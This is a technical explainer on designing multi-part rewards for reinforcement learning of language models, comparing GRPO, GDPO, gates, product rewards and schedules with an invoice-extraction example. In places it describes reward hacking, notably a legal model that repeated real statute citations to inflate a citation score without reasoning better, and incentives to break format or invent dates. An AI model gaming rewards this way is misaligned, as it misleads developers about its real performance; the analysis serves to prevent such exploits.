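The judge's score rose by 0.19 in both models. That is 13% of Granite's total gain and 4% of Qwen's, so most of each total gain came from form. The same judge graded the outputs in both training and testing, and the researchers acknowledge that a policy may learn stylistic habits that the judge overrates. A test on 40 tasks is more convincing. A misled agent completed none of its goals when it had no help or help from the untrained Granite model, but 27.5% with help from the trained one. Without interference, it completed 35.3%.

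GRPO normalises only the total reward, so the paper seems wrong to argue that this normalisation balances the structural scores against the judge's, apart from one weight. *Decomposer* (2026), a study of converting symbolic music into programs, points out that a score with high variance can dominate the advantage whatever the developer intended. If the format total and the judge's score are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 within a group, format accounts for 99% of the variance in the total reward.

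### When different mixtures look alike

GRPO can also erase the difference between a partial and a complete success. For example, a reward might give 1 point for valid JSON and 1 for the right date. If one of two responses to an email scores 0, the other might score 1 (valid JSON with a wrong date) or 2 (valid JSON with the right date). GRPO gives the two responses advantages of −1 and +1 in either case, so it reinforces the wrong date as strongly as the right one.

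Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe this problem and propose normalising each score separately before adding them up. For response $i$ and scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ with weights $w_k$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. The method, which they developed at NVIDIA, then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, so that adding a score doesn't make the updates larger. Before that rescaling, the wrong date in the example still gets +1, but the right one gets +2.

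GDPO also gives more credit for rare successes. Suppose one of four responses has the right date in broken JSON, two have wrong dates in valid JSON, and one fails both checks. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of +0.58. GDPO gives +0.73 to the response with the right date and +0.42 to each of the two with valid JSON.

However, with equal weights, GDPO gives no signal in one of Liu and colleagues' examples, where two of three responses pass only one check and the third passes only the other. They claim that it does, but the normalised scores are +0.71, +0.71, −1.41 for the first check and −0.71, −0.71, +1.41 for the second, which cancel exactly.

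They tested the method on calls to software tools, scoring format as 0 or 1 and correctness from −3 to 3. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, as released | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| with GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| with GRPO, no division by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| with GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, as released | 31.9 | 58.4 |
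| with GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| with GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO's lead is modest, and it is within one point for the larger model's format score. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a model that searches for evidence.

The failure of GRPO without division by the standard deviation matters more for a developer who wants abstention, because leaving out that division is the simplest way to stop GRPO from cancelling λ when answers become rare. Here, it left the model with no correctly formatted output. The wider range of the correctness score may have outweighed the format score, although the model learned the format under standard GRPO with the same sum. GDPO still cancels λ, because it divides the content score by its own standard deviation.

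### Gates

With a gate, the other scores count only if the format is right, so the model learns the format first. *ToolRLA* uses a gate, and CALIF gives its bonus only to responses that meet at least one constraint. If every response in a group fails the gate, the group provides no training signal, even if some of the responses had good content.

Negative content scores can make breaking the format the higher-scoring choice. With λ = 4.5, a date that has a 50% chance of being right scores −1.75 on average, while a malformed response scores 0. A policy that rarely writes `null` can therefore avoid the loss by putting "Here is the JSON:" before its guess. Adding λ to every content score before applying the gate removes this incentive. A right date then scores 5.5, a `null` 4.5, and a wrong date 0, the same as malformed output. Adding the same constant to $R$, $N$ and $W$ leaves the threshold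 at 0.82.

Liu and colleagues used a gate in the opposite direction, counting the easy score only when the hard one was earned. They trained models on maths problems, with one point for a right answer (the hard score) and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (the easy score). A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell at first. On a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight of the length score to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little, and only a weight of 0.25 made the model clearly less likely to stay within the limit.

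They then gave the length point only for right answers. The results for the larger model on AIME are percentages.

| Training | Right answers | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, plain sum | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GRPO, length point only if right | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, plain sum | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GDPO, length point only if right | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The gate raised accuracy but also led to many more overlong answers. On MATH, an easier set of problems, it didn't raise accuracy with either method.

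This reward doesn't suit an invoice grader, because a parser rejects broken JSON, whereas an answer that runs somewhat long is still usable. Giving the format point only for correct dates also puts `null` at a disadvantage, which lowers the threshold from 0.82 to 0.69 (last row of the invoice table).

### Products

When the reward is the product of the two scores, the policy gains more by improving the weaker one. If $f$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 0.3, raising $c$ by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward, while raising $f$ by 0.1 adds only 0.03. In an equally weighted sum, both improvements would add the same amount. But if either score is zero, the product stays at zero even when the other score improves.

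*Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a five-billion-parameter model that converts documents, images, audio and video into JSON records. Its reward combines a gate with a product:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{decodes}]\;\mathbf{1}[\text{has content}]\;\bigl(\Omega \times c\bigr), \qquad \Omega = F\,(1 - 0.6\,P_{\text{repeat}})(1 - 0.7\,P_{\text{under}})$$

The code also limits the product to between 0 and 1. The first gate rejects text that the software can't decode even after repairing it, and the second rejects records without a main content field, which should catch `{}`. The format score $F$ averages four checks: whether the text decodes after repair, whether it decodes without repair, whether the required fields have the right types, and whether the record contains only declared fields. $P_{\text{repeat}}$ penalises repetition and $P_{\text{under}}$ penalises incomplete coverage, both measured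 against a correct record. The maximum repetition penalty still leaves 40% of the reward.

An invoice object that lacks only its closing brace would pass three of the four format checks. If its content scored 0.8, the reward would be 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, more than the 0.5 a valid object would earn with a content score of 0.5. That ranking makes sense for an application that repairs JSON before reading it. A developer whose parser rejects broken JSON should make decoding without repair a requirement for any reward.

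The coverage penalty should not count `null` for a blank due date as missing content, because the policy could then avoid the penalty by inventing a date. Negative content scores can also reward worse JSON. A wrong date that scores −4.5 in a well-formed object would score only −2.25 in one with a format score of 0.5. The Youtu content scores are never negative, and adding λ to the invoice scores makes them nonnegative too.

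The Youtu developers fine-tuned the model on correct records before using this reward, so that enough responses would pass the gates. After reinforcement learning, they added a stage that avoids combining scores into one number. A frozen copy of the model, given the correct record, supplies target probabilities for each token the policy writes. The training loss has separate terms for structure, such as brackets and field names, and for values. In the last four of six rounds, the extra weight on values was ten times that on structure. Because the model went through all these stages, its high benchmark scores are weak evidence for the product reward itself.

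### Schedules

With a schedule, the developer decides what the policy learns first. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, automated the later decisions. Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{primary}} + \sum_{i=1}^{6} \alpha_i R_i, \qquad \alpha_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

where the primary reward measures the quality of the legal answer. The six auxiliary scores cover tags, JSON, the format of citations, style, whether the cited statutes exist, and whether they support the conclusion. Only one auxiliary score is active at a time. The software regularly tests the policy on a development set. If the best result has barely improved over four evaluations, it retires the active score, restores the best version of the model from that phase and activates the next score.

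The JSON score is 1 for an object with all required fields and the right types, 0.5 for valid JSON that lacks a field or has a wrong type, and 0 for anything else. This partial credit reduces the conflict over blank dates but does not remove it. Where the schema requires a date string, a `null` earns 0.5 for format instead of 0. With λ = 1, this raises the threshold from 0 to 0.25, which is half of what it should be.

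The table shows average scores on a benchmark of Chinese court cases for an eight-billion-parameter model that the researchers had already fine-tuned.

| Reinforcement learning | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| Primary reward only | 0.7684 |
| Primary reward plus all six scores throughout | 0.7671 |
| Schedule without restoring earlier versions | 0.7718 |
| Full schedule | 0.7786 |

Adding all six scores at once was no better than leaving them out. The schedule beat the plain sum by only 0.0115. In a separate test of five activation orders, the scores varied by 0.0064, so part of that lead could be due to chance.

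A second experiment gives a stronger reason to retire scores. Hu and colleagues kept the score for real statutes active throughout ordinary GRPO training. This score is the share of citations that match an actual law, so a response with two real citations and one false one scores 0.67. Citing one of the real statutes nine more times raises that to 0.92. The policy learned to repeat citations in this way. Its average score rose from 0.54 to 0.93 and its citations per response from 3.2 to 12.5, but its accuracy in applying statutes hardly changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. With the schedule, the policy had less time to exploit this loophole. Its responses averaged 4.3 citations, and its accuracy reached 0.681.

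Once a schedule retires a score, the remaining reward has to preserve what the policy learned from it. For example, if the content checker extracts the JSON object from the surrounding text, the policy can go back to writing a greeting before the JSON without losing reward. The development test also has to penalize wrong answers. If it counted only right dates, an abstention score would seem to make the policy worse, and the schedule would retire that score and restore a version of the policy that guesses. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated tests and restarts require extra computation.

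The invoice assistant probably needs only a two-stage schedule. The developer would first reward valid JSON until nearly every response passes, with `null` allowed as a value and included in some of the prompt's examples. The reward would then change to 5.5 for a correct date, 4.5 for a `null` and 0 for a wrong date or malformed output. With constrained decoding, the developer can skip the first stage.
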